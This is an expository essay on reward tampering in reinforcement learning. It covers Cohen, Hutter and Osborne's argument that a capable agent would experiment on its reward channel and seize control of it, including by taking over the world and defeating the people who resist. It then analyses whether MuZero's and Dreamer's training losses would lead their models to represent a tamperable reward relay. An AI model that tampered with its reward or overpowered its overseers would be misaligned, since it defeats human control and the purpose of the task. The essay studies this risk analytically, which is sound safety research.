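*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the best-known argument that a capable agent would come to model its reward process. The agent in the paper learns about its goal from its observations, so reward is an input from the start.

Cohen explains the argument at length in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is truthfully how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. The agent still has to get the number, so its designers point a camera at the box, run a program that reads the digits, and pass the result to the agent as reward.

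The agent has to learn what determines its reward. Cohen describes two hypotheses, a distal model in which reward equals the number on the box and a proximal model in which it equals the number the camera captures. Other hypotheses equate reward with something further along the chain, such as the number sent down the wire after the program has read the digits. As long as nobody interferes, all of these hypotheses predict exactly the same rewards, so even a long and perfect record of past rewards gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

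The distal and proximal models predict different rewards if somebody holds a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the distal model's prediction is wrong and the proximal model's is right.

As Cohen and colleagues put it, an agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. It may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that". Any evidence about the goal must arrive as a signal, and every signal is consistent with the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.

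In the interview, one of the hosts suggests showing the agent a few sheets of paper during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the mark is a signal too. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the proximal model becomes "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which fits the new data just as well. He grants that the revised model is a little more complicated, and that enough such measures might make it so complicated that the agent never considers it. He would like people to investigate whether that can work.

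As in the earlier keyboard example, an agent that finds both models plausible has a reason to test them, and here it can do so with a sheet of paper. Once the test rules out the distal model, the agent's best plan is to gain lasting control of the number the camera records and prevent anyone from interfering. Cohen argues that a sufficiently capable agent would do this by taking over the world.

### The six assumptions

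Cohen lists what the argument assumes in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

1. The agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
4. Experiments that separate the two models are possible and cheap.
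5. With a rich enough set of actions, the agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control over its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as the people who try to stop it.

The argument depends most on the assumption about hypotheses, because an agent that never forms the proximal model cannot test it. Cohen defends the assumption with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. A human therapist forms hypotheses about what causes the depression and what might relieve it, and it is hard to see how an agent could outperform the therapist without doing the same. Critics object that a trained agent need not be trying to get reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent can master some tasks only by learning from reward as it goes.

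Cohen thinks the bias against the proximal model depends on the agent's circumstances. For an agent that only ever plays chess, a world consisting of a chessboard is far simpler to specify than one containing the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. Such an agent would never spend time on the second hypothesis. But an agent that already has to model cameras and computers for its work can add the proximal model with little extra complexity. Cohen also expects designers to start many advanced agents from pre-trained models that already contain such knowledge.

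How much bias is too much depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent in the relay example has never seen a bridged relay and gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that bridging would increase its reward. It can bridge once and then go back to work. With a discount factor of 0.9, bridging returns 9 if the hypothesis is right and 5.4 if it is wrong, compared with 6 for never trying, so bridging is better when $p$ exceeds 1/6. The general threshold is $1.5(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. MuZero's discount factor in Atari is 0.997, which would lower the threshold to about 0.45 per cent. At that threshold, under AIXI's weighting, a hypothesis would still be worth testing if its program were seven bits longer than its only rival's, but not eight. With a discount factor below 0.6, no probability is high enough to make bridging worthwhile. This fits Cohen's remark that a short-sighted agent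 escapes the argument because experiments take up too much of the future it cares about.

### Which assumptions MuZero and Dreamer meet

Neither MuZero nor Dreamer generates hypotheses in the sense the argument needs. Each has one set of weights and produces one prediction of reward for a given latent state and action. Dreamer's latent state is partly random, so it can represent uncertainty about what happens next, but the model doesn't assign probabilities to competing explanations of where reward comes from. If the number on the box and the number in the camera image agree throughout training, the network fits some function that matches both. Its predictions when they disagree depend on its architecture and the details of training. The published versions of MuZero and Dreamer don't take past rewards as input, but a recurrent world model that did, trained on varied enough data, could learn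 to track competing explanations in its latent state, much as RL² does with possible tasks.

MuZero and Dreamer don't plan experiments either. An experiment is worth doing only if the agent expects to predict better afterwards. When MuZero simulates holding up a sheet of paper, its own model generates the reward, which doesn't change any later prediction, so the test looks like a wasted step. MuZero explores by sampling its real actions at random, favoring those its search visited most often, and Schrittwieser and colleagues reduce this randomness in the second half of training. Dreamer's training rewards its policy for keeping some randomness. Either system could therefore hold up the paper by chance, but not in order to learn from the result.

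On the assumptions about bias and cost, the games in which researchers usually train these systems resemble Cohen's chess exception. The simplest explanation of reward in Go is about the stones, and an agent could not learn from any sequence of legal moves whether a program or a person counted them. MuZero's long horizon would make experiments more worthwhile, but it has none to run. The last two assumptions concern an agent with far more options and capability than a trained Atari player with a joystick.

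Part of the argument applies to both systems, because training is itself a slow kind of inference. Suppose the training data include a few hundred steps with the paper in front of the camera, and the paper is visible in the observations. The targets for those steps are the received rewards, which depend on the paper. A model that predicts the number on the box gets these targets wrong, so gradient descent moves the weights towards a model that predicts the number the camera sees. No data could push the weights the other way, because the loss contains only the received reward. Whether such steps get into the data depends on accidents, exploration and the people who run the training.

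## What value equivalence requires of a model

MuZero's model learns to predict reward, value and policy, none of which describes the world. The model therefore represents a fact about the relay, or about any other link in a process that provides reward, only if that fact improves one of these predictions.

### How MuZero trains its model

The model consists of three neural networks that train together. Two of them are the representation function $h_\theta$, which encodes past observations, and the dynamics function $g_\theta$, which takes one simulated step and predicts its reward. The third, the prediction function, supplies the policy and the value:

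$$\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

Here $v^k$ is the estimated value of the latent state, and $\mathbf{p}^k$ gives each action a probability, in effect a guess at what the search would choose. In Atari, the representation function compresses about 1.2 million input numbers into a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in all. Schrittwieser and colleagues put no further condition on what those numbers mean. The numbers don't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

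A training step starts from a moment $t$ drawn from the replay buffer. The representation function encodes the observations up to $t$. The program then applies the dynamics function five times, using the five actions that the agent really took after $t$ and no further observations. Researchers call this unrolling the model for $K = 5$ steps. After each step, the program compares the model's outputs with three targets:

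- The target for the reward is the received reward, $u_{t+k}$.
- The target for the policy is $\pi_{t+k}$, which records how often the search visited each action when the agent was really at that point.
- The target for the value is a sum of received rewards, completed by an estimate of what comes later.

In Atari, the value target covers the next $n = 10$ rewards and then uses $\nu$, the value that the search estimated at that later point:

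$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The loss adds up the three errors over the unroll, plus a term that keeps the weights $\theta$ small:

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k_t) \right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent adjusts all three networks together, using errors backpropagated through the whole unroll. An error in the fifth predicted reward can therefore change how the model handles the first action.

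Training a model to predict rewards and values can lead it to represent a relay. Suppose one record starts with an intact relay, and the agent bridges it and then waits four times, receiving rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. A second record starts from the same situation, but the agent waits five times and receives 0 every time. The model gets no observations during the unroll, so only the first action distinguishes the two records. To predict both, the dynamics function has to output different latent states after "bridge" and after "wait", and keep them different through the waits that follow. A latent variable that maintains this difference represents the relay's condition. The value targets also train the model to distinguish the two cases. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten rewards of 1 contribute 6.51 to the target after bridging, and the search's estimate, once accurate, supplies the rest of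 the true value of 10.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this loss has no explicit target for the transition from one state to the next. If two situations lead to the same rewards, values and policies whatever the agent does, the model can give them the same latent state without increasing the loss.

### Bellman operators and equivalent models

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this freedom into a definition. A model in their sense is a pair $m = (r, p)$ that contains the expected reward for every state and action and the probabilities of the next state. Each policy $\pi$ has a Bellman operator, which takes a guess $v$ about the value of every state and returns a revised guess:

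$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, A)}\left[ r(s, A) + \gamma v(S') \right]$$

The revised guess is the expected reward from one step plus the discounted old guess for wherever that step leads. In the relay example, we can start with a guess of 0 everywhere and revise it repeatedly for the policy that always works. The guess for an intact relay becomes 0.6, then 1.14, then 1.626, and approaches 6. The guess for a bridged relay becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches 10. These limits are the policy's true values.

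Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Grimm and colleagues call two models, $m$ and $\tilde{m}$, value equivalent for these sets when both turn every function in $\mathcal{V}$ into the same revised guess under every policy in $\Pi$:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model. The true model is always equivalent to the environment, and adding a policy or function to the sets can rule out other models but never admit new ones. When the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the true model is equivalent, so a network too small to represent it cannot represent any equivalent model.

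Grimm and colleagues prove that one policy per action is enough to stand in for all policies, as long as the chosen policies together cover every action in every state. In the relay example, "always work", "always wait" and "always bridge" are enough. A function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set adds no new requirement, so four linearly independent functions cover every possible function on four states.

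They also give a bound on how much freedom remains. Suppose the rewards are known, there are $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, and $\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ is the set of transition probabilities that are value equivalent to the true ones. Then

$$\dim[\mathbb{P}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})] \le |\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. The dimension is, roughly, how many numbers in the model can still vary freely. The relay example has 4 states and 3 actions, which gives the following.

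| Policies | Functions | Bound | Numbers actually free | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work, always wait | Four, one for each state | 4 × (12 − 8) = 16 | 12 | Where "bridge" leads |
| The same and always bridge | Four, one for each state | 4 × (12 − 12) = 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| The same and always bridge | Two, one for each condition of the relay | 4 × (12 − 6) = 24 | 12 | Whether the box ends in place |

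The bound is too high because it ignores that probabilities add up to 1. Without "always bridge", each of the four states has three free probabilities for where "bridge" leads, or 12 in total. The remaining policies fully determine the model's predictions for working and waiting but don't constrain its predictions for bridging.

If the functions ignore the box, each of the 12 combinations of state and action has one free number left, the chance that the box ends in place. The relay's next condition is fixed in all 12. A model in this class can therefore be completely wrong about how the box moves. It must still be right about the relay and the expected reward, but it can store the 0.6 for work directly without representing where the box is.

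Grimm and colleagues tested the principle in small environments, including a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling object. Value-equivalent models led to better policies than models of the same limited size trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The data came from a policy that picked actions uniformly at random. In the relay example, such a policy would bridge on a third of all steps, so the first row of the table would never apply.

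### Proper value equivalence

Most functions on states are not the value of any policy, and a planner has little use for them. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore kept only the value functions themselves. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if it gives every policy in the set its true value in every state:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde{m} : \tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi\}$$

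This is a weaker requirement, and many models can meet it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy. In a four-rooms grid, Grimm and colleagues drew one such model at random and followed the best policy through it. The simulated path included many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$. For example, $y$ might be the background of an image. A value-equivalent model can then give $y$ any behaviour.

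The box's current position affects neither the next position nor the reward, but it can't take the place of $y$ because a policy can depend on it. With an intact relay, a policy that works when the box is in place and waits when it isn't has a value of 1.30 if the box starts in place and 0 if it doesn't. A model must therefore include the box's position to give this policy its true values. If $\Pi$ contains only policies that don't depend on the box's position, a model with just two states, intact and bridged, gives them all their true values. This model is enough for planning, because the best policy doesn't depend on the box's position.

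The relay can't be left out of the model in the same way. Every policy has a value of at most 9 starting from an intact relay and exactly 10 starting from a bridged one. A model with the right value in every state therefore has to distinguish the two conditions, even for a policy that never bridges the relay.

A model can distinguish the two conditions without representing how to get from one to the other. Grimm and colleagues prove that a model with the right values for all deterministic policies, meaning those that never choose at random, is good enough to plan optimally. In the relay example, suppose a model predicts that bridging an intact relay gives a reward of 0.9 at once and leaves the state unchanged. A deterministic policy that bridges in that state will do so again at every step, for a return of $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, which is correct. All the other values are correct too, and a planner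 that uses this model will correctly choose to bridge. But no action in the model changes the relay from intact to bridged. If the planner simulates "bridge" and then "wait", the model predicts rewards of 0.9 and 0, where the environment would give 0 and 1. The model fails the test for grade 4 even though it assigns the correct value to tampering.

The error would show up when evaluating a policy that chooses between working and bridging with equal probability, because that policy's true value from an intact relay is 8.73 and the model gives 7.5. It would also show up in MuZero's loss once the data include the action "bridge", because the reward received for that step is 0.

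### From every state to the states the agent visits

Value equivalence is a condition on all states. A training loss can only average over the states in the data. Grimm and colleagues connect the two with an inequality. Let $\pi$ be the policy that MuZero follows while it collects data, $d_\pi$ the distribution of states it visits, and $\ell^\mu$ a simplified version of MuZero's loss. With some constant $C$,

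$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[\ell^\mu(S_t)\right] \ge \left(\ell^K_{\{\pi\},\infty}(m^*, \tilde{m})\right)^2$$

The right-hand side is the model's squared error, relative to the true environment $m^*$, in evaluating $\pi$ after $K$ simulated steps, so a low loss guarantees a low error. The derivation replaces MuZero's encoding of rewards and values with plain squared errors, treats the search's value estimate as equal to the network's, and assumes that value errors are spread fairly smoothly over states. The guarantee also covers only one policy, and the error weights each state by how often that policy visits it.

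Suppose the agent in the relay example works and sometimes waits but never bridges, and the relay is intact in every record. A model with a single state then fits all the data. It predicts 0.6 for "work" and 0 for "wait", and no model can do better on these records, because whether the work succeeds is random. The data don't constrain its prediction for "bridge", which is whatever its weights happen to produce. The proof that value-equivalent models are good enough for planning also no longer applies. Grimm and colleagues note that it fails if the set of policies omits even one deterministic policy, since that policy might be the only optimal one. Here the set omits the policies that bridge, and a planner that uses the one-state model can end up with a return of 6 when 9 is available.

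Whether the error gets corrected depends on the model's arbitrary prediction. If the model predicts 0.3 for "bridge" and no change of state, the planner keeps choosing to work and the error stays. If the model predicts 0.7, bridging looks better than working, so the agent tries it. The agent receives 0 on that step and 1 on every step afterwards, and the model would learn about the relay from those records.

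MuZero's search makes this accident less likely. Schrittwieser and colleagues let the search include illegal moves below its starting point, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its training data. It would learn to give "bridge" almost no probability for the same reason. The search gives rarely tried actions a bonus proportional to this probability. With a probability of 0.001 and the 50 simulations that MuZero uses in Atari, the bonus is about $1.25 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.009$, which is small compared with the 0 to 1 range of the normalised values. The search would therefore hardly ever simulate bridging, let alone select it.

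Even a little exploration, though, can give MuZero many examples of bridging, because it trains on so much data. Suppose the agent bridges on one step in 10,000, in episodes of 200 steps. About 2 per cent of episodes then contain a bridged relay. Schrittwieser and colleagues keep the most recent 125,000 sequences of 200 steps in their Atari buffer. If each sequence were one such episode, about 2,500 of them would include the effects of bridging. Their program also samples moments more often if the search's value estimate differed a lot from the observed return, but it scales down the loss on those moments to compensate. Surprising records therefore appear more often in training but don't count for more on average.

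Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set of policies directly. They stored past versions of the agent's policy and value function and added a loss for evaluating those policies too. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games. But the program still evaluated the stored policies on rewards from the agent's own records, so the change can't provide information about actions missing from those records.

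Data that cover every action in every state may still not rule out a false model. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, considers an environment in which only the last action matters. The reward is 1 if an episode ends with "left" and 0 if it ends with "right". A false model makes the same predictions, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for choosing "right" at every step. Random data cover each real state and action well, but they expose the error only if some episode consists entirely of "right". With 20 steps, that happens about once in a million episodes. A loss based only on the rewards along an unroll tests whole sequences of actions, so tampering that takes a long and exact sequence could remain untested even in a large dataset. Jiang shows that a model trained to predict the next state would not have this problem,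 because it could learn from single steps that the history makes no difference.

### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

In the original MuZero, the dynamics function is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always lead to the same next latent state. Stochastic environments cause problems for such a model and, in a different way, for models that sample their next state.

Jiang gives an example in which a MuZero-style loss is lower for a false model than for the true one. From the starting state, any action leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The data come from random actions. The true model samples its own A or C, which matches the real state only half the time, so its mean squared error is 1/2. A false model that always predicts a third state, B, where both actions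 give a reward of 1/2, has an error of 1/4. But a policy that chooses the rewarded action in each state has a true value of 1, and its value under the false model is 1/2.

States A and C could be two conditions of a reward mechanism that changes by chance. The loss would favour a model in which the mechanism is always half in one condition and half in the other. If the agent can see the mechanism, MuZero can still encode its actual condition after the real step. The error affects the simulated future, where no plan can include checking the mechanism and then deciding what to do.

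*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this fault. When a model draws random next states $\hat{x}$, its expected loss is the error that the designers care about plus the variance of the predicted value, $\mathrm{Var}(V(\hat{x}))$. Suppose some event leaves the relay intact or bridged with equal probability, and the agent always works, so that the two outcomes have values of 6 and 10. A model that draws them correctly receives a penalty of 4. A model that always predicts some state with a value of 8 receives no penalty, although the relay has no such state. Voelcker and colleagues remove the penalty by estimating the variance from several draws and subtracting it. This correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoid robots and made a smaller difference on simulated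 dogs.

Deterministic models avoid the penalty. The 2025 paper proves that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the expected value exactly even when the environment is random. This result is more reassuring for planning than for representation, because the proof requires only that the predicted next state have the right value, and that state need not resemble anything that can really happen.

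*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) describes a further problem with how MuZero learns values. Training moves the value of the simulated next state towards the return that followed the real next state. Even if the model's probabilities are perfect, it can draw "bridged" when the real relay stayed intact, and training then moves the value of a bridged relay towards 6. When Voelcker and colleagues added strong noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid, the performance of their MuZero-style agent fell to that of a baseline without any value-based loss for its model.

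These faults do not arise in the basic relay example. Its only random event is whether the box ends in place, which does not affect later values for policies that ignore the box. The relay changes only when the agent bridges it. The faults would matter for a mechanism that fails on its own, such as a worn scale or a human rater who is sometimes distracted.

### Does training on reward discard everything else?

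Some people draw the stronger conclusion from value equivalence that an agent trained on reward for long enough will discard everything about the world that doesn't affect reward. For example, if an agent playing the board game Othello could win by pressing a button on its first move, the optimal agent would press it and have no use for any knowledge of Othello. A similar case exists in chess, where endgame databases contain perfect play for every position they cover, but none of the concepts a human player would use to find it.

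The main objection is that this describes an agent that has finished learning. Developers stop training long before that point because continuing would cost more than it gained. Many different settings of a network's weights can also produce the same optimal play, some through a detailed model of the board and others through rules of thumb. Which settings a network ends up with depends on where it starts and which solutions gradient descent tends to find from there, so they can't be determined from a proof that training would eventually reach an optimal policy.

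Defenders of the claim concede much of this for large systems. If engineers used a large pre-trained model to control a robot, the model would probably never train long enough to lose most of its information about the world, and it would have the capacity to keep that information. The defenders expect the loss to occur in smaller networks that engineers train to copy the large model's behaviour with less computation. They also accept that a designer can prevent the loss by training the network to predict the state of the world as well.

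The claim is plausible for wallpaper, raindrops and the box's current position. But if the agent can affect the reward mechanism, the claim implies that the model has to represent that mechanism, which is the opposite of what people usually expect. The perfected Othello agent no longer represents the game, but it has to represent the button, because the button determines the result. The relay plays the same role in the relay example. Bridging it raises the return from 6 to 9, so an agent that represents only what matters for reward has to represent the relay. Once the agent bridges the relay at the start of every episode, records of working with an intact relay gradually leave the buffer. The model could then lose the information that work ever earned 0.6, but it would still have to predict that rewards of 1 follow the action "bridge".

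Some mechanisms are irrelevant by this standard, such as the fixed code that reads the score in an Atari game. A mechanism can also be irrelevant because tampering with it doesn't increase the agent's discounted return, as with the relay at a discount factor of 0.5. An optimal agent then leaves the relay alone, and its model doesn't need to represent it.

The argument about perfected agents also assumes that the agent has found the best policy, and with a discount factor of 0.9 that means it has already bridged the relay. An agent that has only worked and waited is stuck at a return of 6, and in its data the relay makes no more difference than the wallpaper. The objection about unfinished training therefore matters most for facts that make no difference in the data until the agent acts on them. Unlimited training with enough exploration would lead the model to include the relay, but training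 that stops before the agent has bridged it could leave a competent agent with a model that omits the relay.

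## What reconstructing observations adds

A value-equivalent model can leave out a relay that the agent never bridges. Dreamer's model is also trained to reconstruct observations. If the relay is visible in the camera image, the model is trained to reconstruct the relay's condition, even if that condition has never affected a reward.

### The parts of DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes the journal version of DreamerV3, the Dreamer system discussed so far. Its world model has six parts, whose weights $\phi$ are trained together. In the equations below, $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with it, and $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The latent state $s_t$ consists of $h_t$ and $z_t$. A hat marks a prediction, and $\sim$ means sampling from a probability distribution,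 in which a dot stands for the sampled quantity.

| Part | Equation | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Carries memory forward and adds the last action |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Adds the current observation |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)$ | Guesses $z_t$ without the observation |
| Reward predictor | $\hat{r}_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t)$ | Predicts the received reward |
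| Continuation predictor | $\hat{c}_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t)$ | Predicts whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | $\hat{x}_t \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t)$ | Regenerates the observation |

The recurrent state $h_t$ is a deterministic function of its inputs, while $z_t$ is a list of codes, each sampled at random from a small set.

Suppose the camera sees both the box and the relay, and a lamp on the relay lights up when it is bridged. After waiting, the agent chooses "bridge". The sequence model combines the old latent state with this action to give $h_t$. The dynamics predictor uses $h_t$ alone to predict $\hat{z}_t$, which should represent a lit lamp and a box out of place. When the real image arrives, the encoder computes the actual $z_t$. The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and the reward predictor should output 0, because the relay was still intact before the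 action. To imagine a future, the program skips the encoder and passes $\hat{z}_t$ to the next step.

The loss is a weighted sum of three terms, added up over training sequences of 64 steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\right]$$

The prediction loss covers the observation, the reward and the continuation flag:

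$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln p_\phi(c_t \mid s_t)$$

The reward predictor assigns a probability to each of many exponentially spaced reward values. Training adjusts these probabilities, so a reward of 10,000 from tampering would not produce larger gradients than a reward of 1.

The other two terms compare the encoder's distribution with the dynamics predictor's guess:

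$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}\left[\text{sg}(q_\phi) \,\|\, p_\phi\right]\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \text{KL}\left[q_\phi \,\|\, \text{sg}(p_\phi)\right]\right)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the observation added to what the model had already predicted. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", makes training treat its contents as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore improves the prediction, while the representation loss changes the encoder to make its output easier to predict. The output would be easiest to predict if the encoder ignored the image completely, so Hafner and colleagues switch both losses off below 1 nat.

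In the relay example, these terms don't push the encoder to drop any information. While the agent works, the only thing the model can't predict is whether the box will end in place, which amounts to 0.67 nats. In a real camera scene the total is usually higher, and each extra nat then adds 0.1 to the encoder's loss.

The decoder alone requires only that the latent state describe the present image. The dynamics loss also trains $h_t$ to predict what the encoder will output. A record in which the agent bridges the relay therefore trains the model to predict a lit lamp after "bridge", even if the reward on that step is the same as the reward for waiting. MuZero's loss does not train this prediction when the rewards, values and search results in the record stay the same.

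### Learning to act without the decoder

DreamerV3 trains two further networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. The program takes latent states that the encoder computed from stored observations and continues each one in imagination for 15 steps. At each step the actor picks an action, the sequence model and dynamics predictor produce the next latent state, and the model predicts the reward and the continuation flag. The estimated return then combines the predicted rewards with the critic's values $v_t$:

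$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.997 and $\lambda$ is 0.95, and the last return in the sequence is the critic's value. Training makes an imagined action more likely if the return after it was higher than the critic's estimate. An actor can therefore learn to bridge the relay if high predicted rewards or values follow "bridge" in imagined sequences.

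In the real environment, the agent runs the encoder and the sequence model, then samples an action from the actor. It never generates an image, so deleting the decoder after training would not change its behaviour. The decoder affects behaviour only by shaping the latent state during training.

The critic also learns directly from received rewards. Hafner and colleagues train it on stored sequences, weighted at 0.3, as well as imagined ones, to help where rewards are hard to predict. If the buffer contains episodes with a lit lamp and a reward at every step, the critic can learn a high value for a lit lamp even while the reward predictor still gets those steps wrong.

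### Which signals shape the latent state

Gradients from reward prediction and from image reconstruction both train the encoder and the sequence model. Hafner and colleagues tested which mattered more on 14 tasks, using one variant in which reward and value gradients could not shape the latent state and another in which reconstruction gradients could not. They report learning curves for each task but no table of scores. Dreamer's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, and the reward and value gradients improved it further on some of the tasks.

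With the reward gradient blocked, the reward predictor still learns, but it uses a latent state trained on other objectives. Dreamer's good results in this condition mean that a latent state trained to reconstruct the image usually contains most of what the reward predictor needs. This fits the usual benchmarks, where most of what determines reward is on the screen. The extra gradients may have helped on some tasks because something important for reward took up little of the image, but the curves aren't enough to confirm this.

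The mention of value gradients reflects a design change. In the first version of the paper, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model, critic and actor without sharing gradients, so values did not directly affect the latent state. In the later ablation, value gradients did affect it. This gives the model a second way to learn about a hidden mechanism, because a bridged relay changes the value of a state as well as the next reward.

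The ablation is good evidence that reconstruction helps Dreamer learn its tasks. But it measured scores, not the contents of the latent state, so it doesn't show whether a model that reconstructs the scene also represents the condition of a particular small part of it.

### Dreamer 4

The next generation separates the two signals in time. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, present Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings, without ever playing the game during training. The data consist of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions. Training has three phases:

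1. A network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames and redraw them, from images with up to 90 per cent of their patches missing. Its weights then stay fixed. A large transformer, the dynamics model, learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. There is no reward in this phase.
2. The program adds small networks that predict actions and rewards, for the present step and the next eight, given the task. The transformer keeps training on video prediction alongside these new losses.
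3. The policy improves by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences, with rewards from the reward predictor. Only the policy and a new value network change.

For the second phase, Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks and derived a reward of 0 or 1 for each from game events recorded in the dataset. The process that provides reward is therefore a labelling procedure applied to old recordings, and the players could not have interfered with it, so the recordings contain no example of a changed evaluator for a model to learn from.

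The order of training also limits what reward can add. In DreamerV3, an error in predicted reward can change the encoder. In Dreamer 4, it can change the transformer during the second phase, but not the tokenizer. If the tokenizer has left the lamp out of its compressed frames, reward training can't recover it from the image. The transformer could still use the agent's actions as a clue, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds.

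During the third phase, the policy is trained to maximize predicted reward while the reward predictor stays fixed. If a DreamerV3 agent learned to exploit a false prediction, it would act on it, receive less reward than predicted and store the actual reward for further training. Dreamer 4 collects no new rewards, so the false prediction remains uncorrected. A penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour limits how much the policy exploits such errors, and would also discourage it from bridging a relay that the players never bridged.

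The agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of its hour-long test episodes and a diamond in 0.7 per cent. In a separate test, human players tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. Hafner and colleagues note that items in the simulated inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. This weakness bears on reward because the diamond challenge depends on those items, which cover a small part of the screen.

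### A visible relay that varies

If some recorded images show a lit lamp and others show a dark one, a model with no variable for the lamp can't redraw all of them correctly. The reconstruction loss therefore favours encoding the lamp's state. But the lamp may fill only a small part of the image. Dreamer's Minecraft image has $64 \times 64$ pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 values in total. A lamp of 2 by 2 pixels accounts for 12 of them, about 0.1 per cent.

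Suppose the decoder's loss is half the squared error, summed over all values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lamp, which covers 12 of these values, changes from black to white. If the lamp is lit in half of the images, a model without a lamp variable minimizes its loss by drawing the lamp grey, which adds $\frac{1}{2} \times 12 \times 0.25 = 1.5$ to the loss per image. An error of about 4 brightness levels out of 255 across the rest of the image would add the same amount. If the lamp is lit in one image out of a hundred, the average added loss falls to 0.059, which is equivalent to an error of less than one brightness level across the rest of the image.

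The reward loss can do even less to make the model encode the relay. Suppose the agent always works and the relay is bridged on one step out of a hundred. Dreamer's reward predictor receives the latent state after the new image has arrived, so its input can include whether the work succeeded. It needs the lamp only when the box is out of place, which happens on 40 per cent of steps. Leaving out the lamp raises the reward predictor's loss by an average of 0.022 nats per step, compared with 0.059 for the decoder. So reconstructing even these four pixels does more to make the model encode the relay than predicting rewards does.

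The comparison depends on contrast, because the loss squares the difference. A lamp that changes by only a quarter of the full brightness range adds 0.0037 to the decoder's loss, about a sixth of what it adds to the reward predictor's. Hafner and colleagues do not measure how well Dreamer encodes small objects, so these figures describe the incentive, not what a trained network does. They do say that individual pixels may matter for the task in games with static backgrounds, and that the encoder needs a weak penalty to pick up such detail. This is one reason the representation loss has a small weight.

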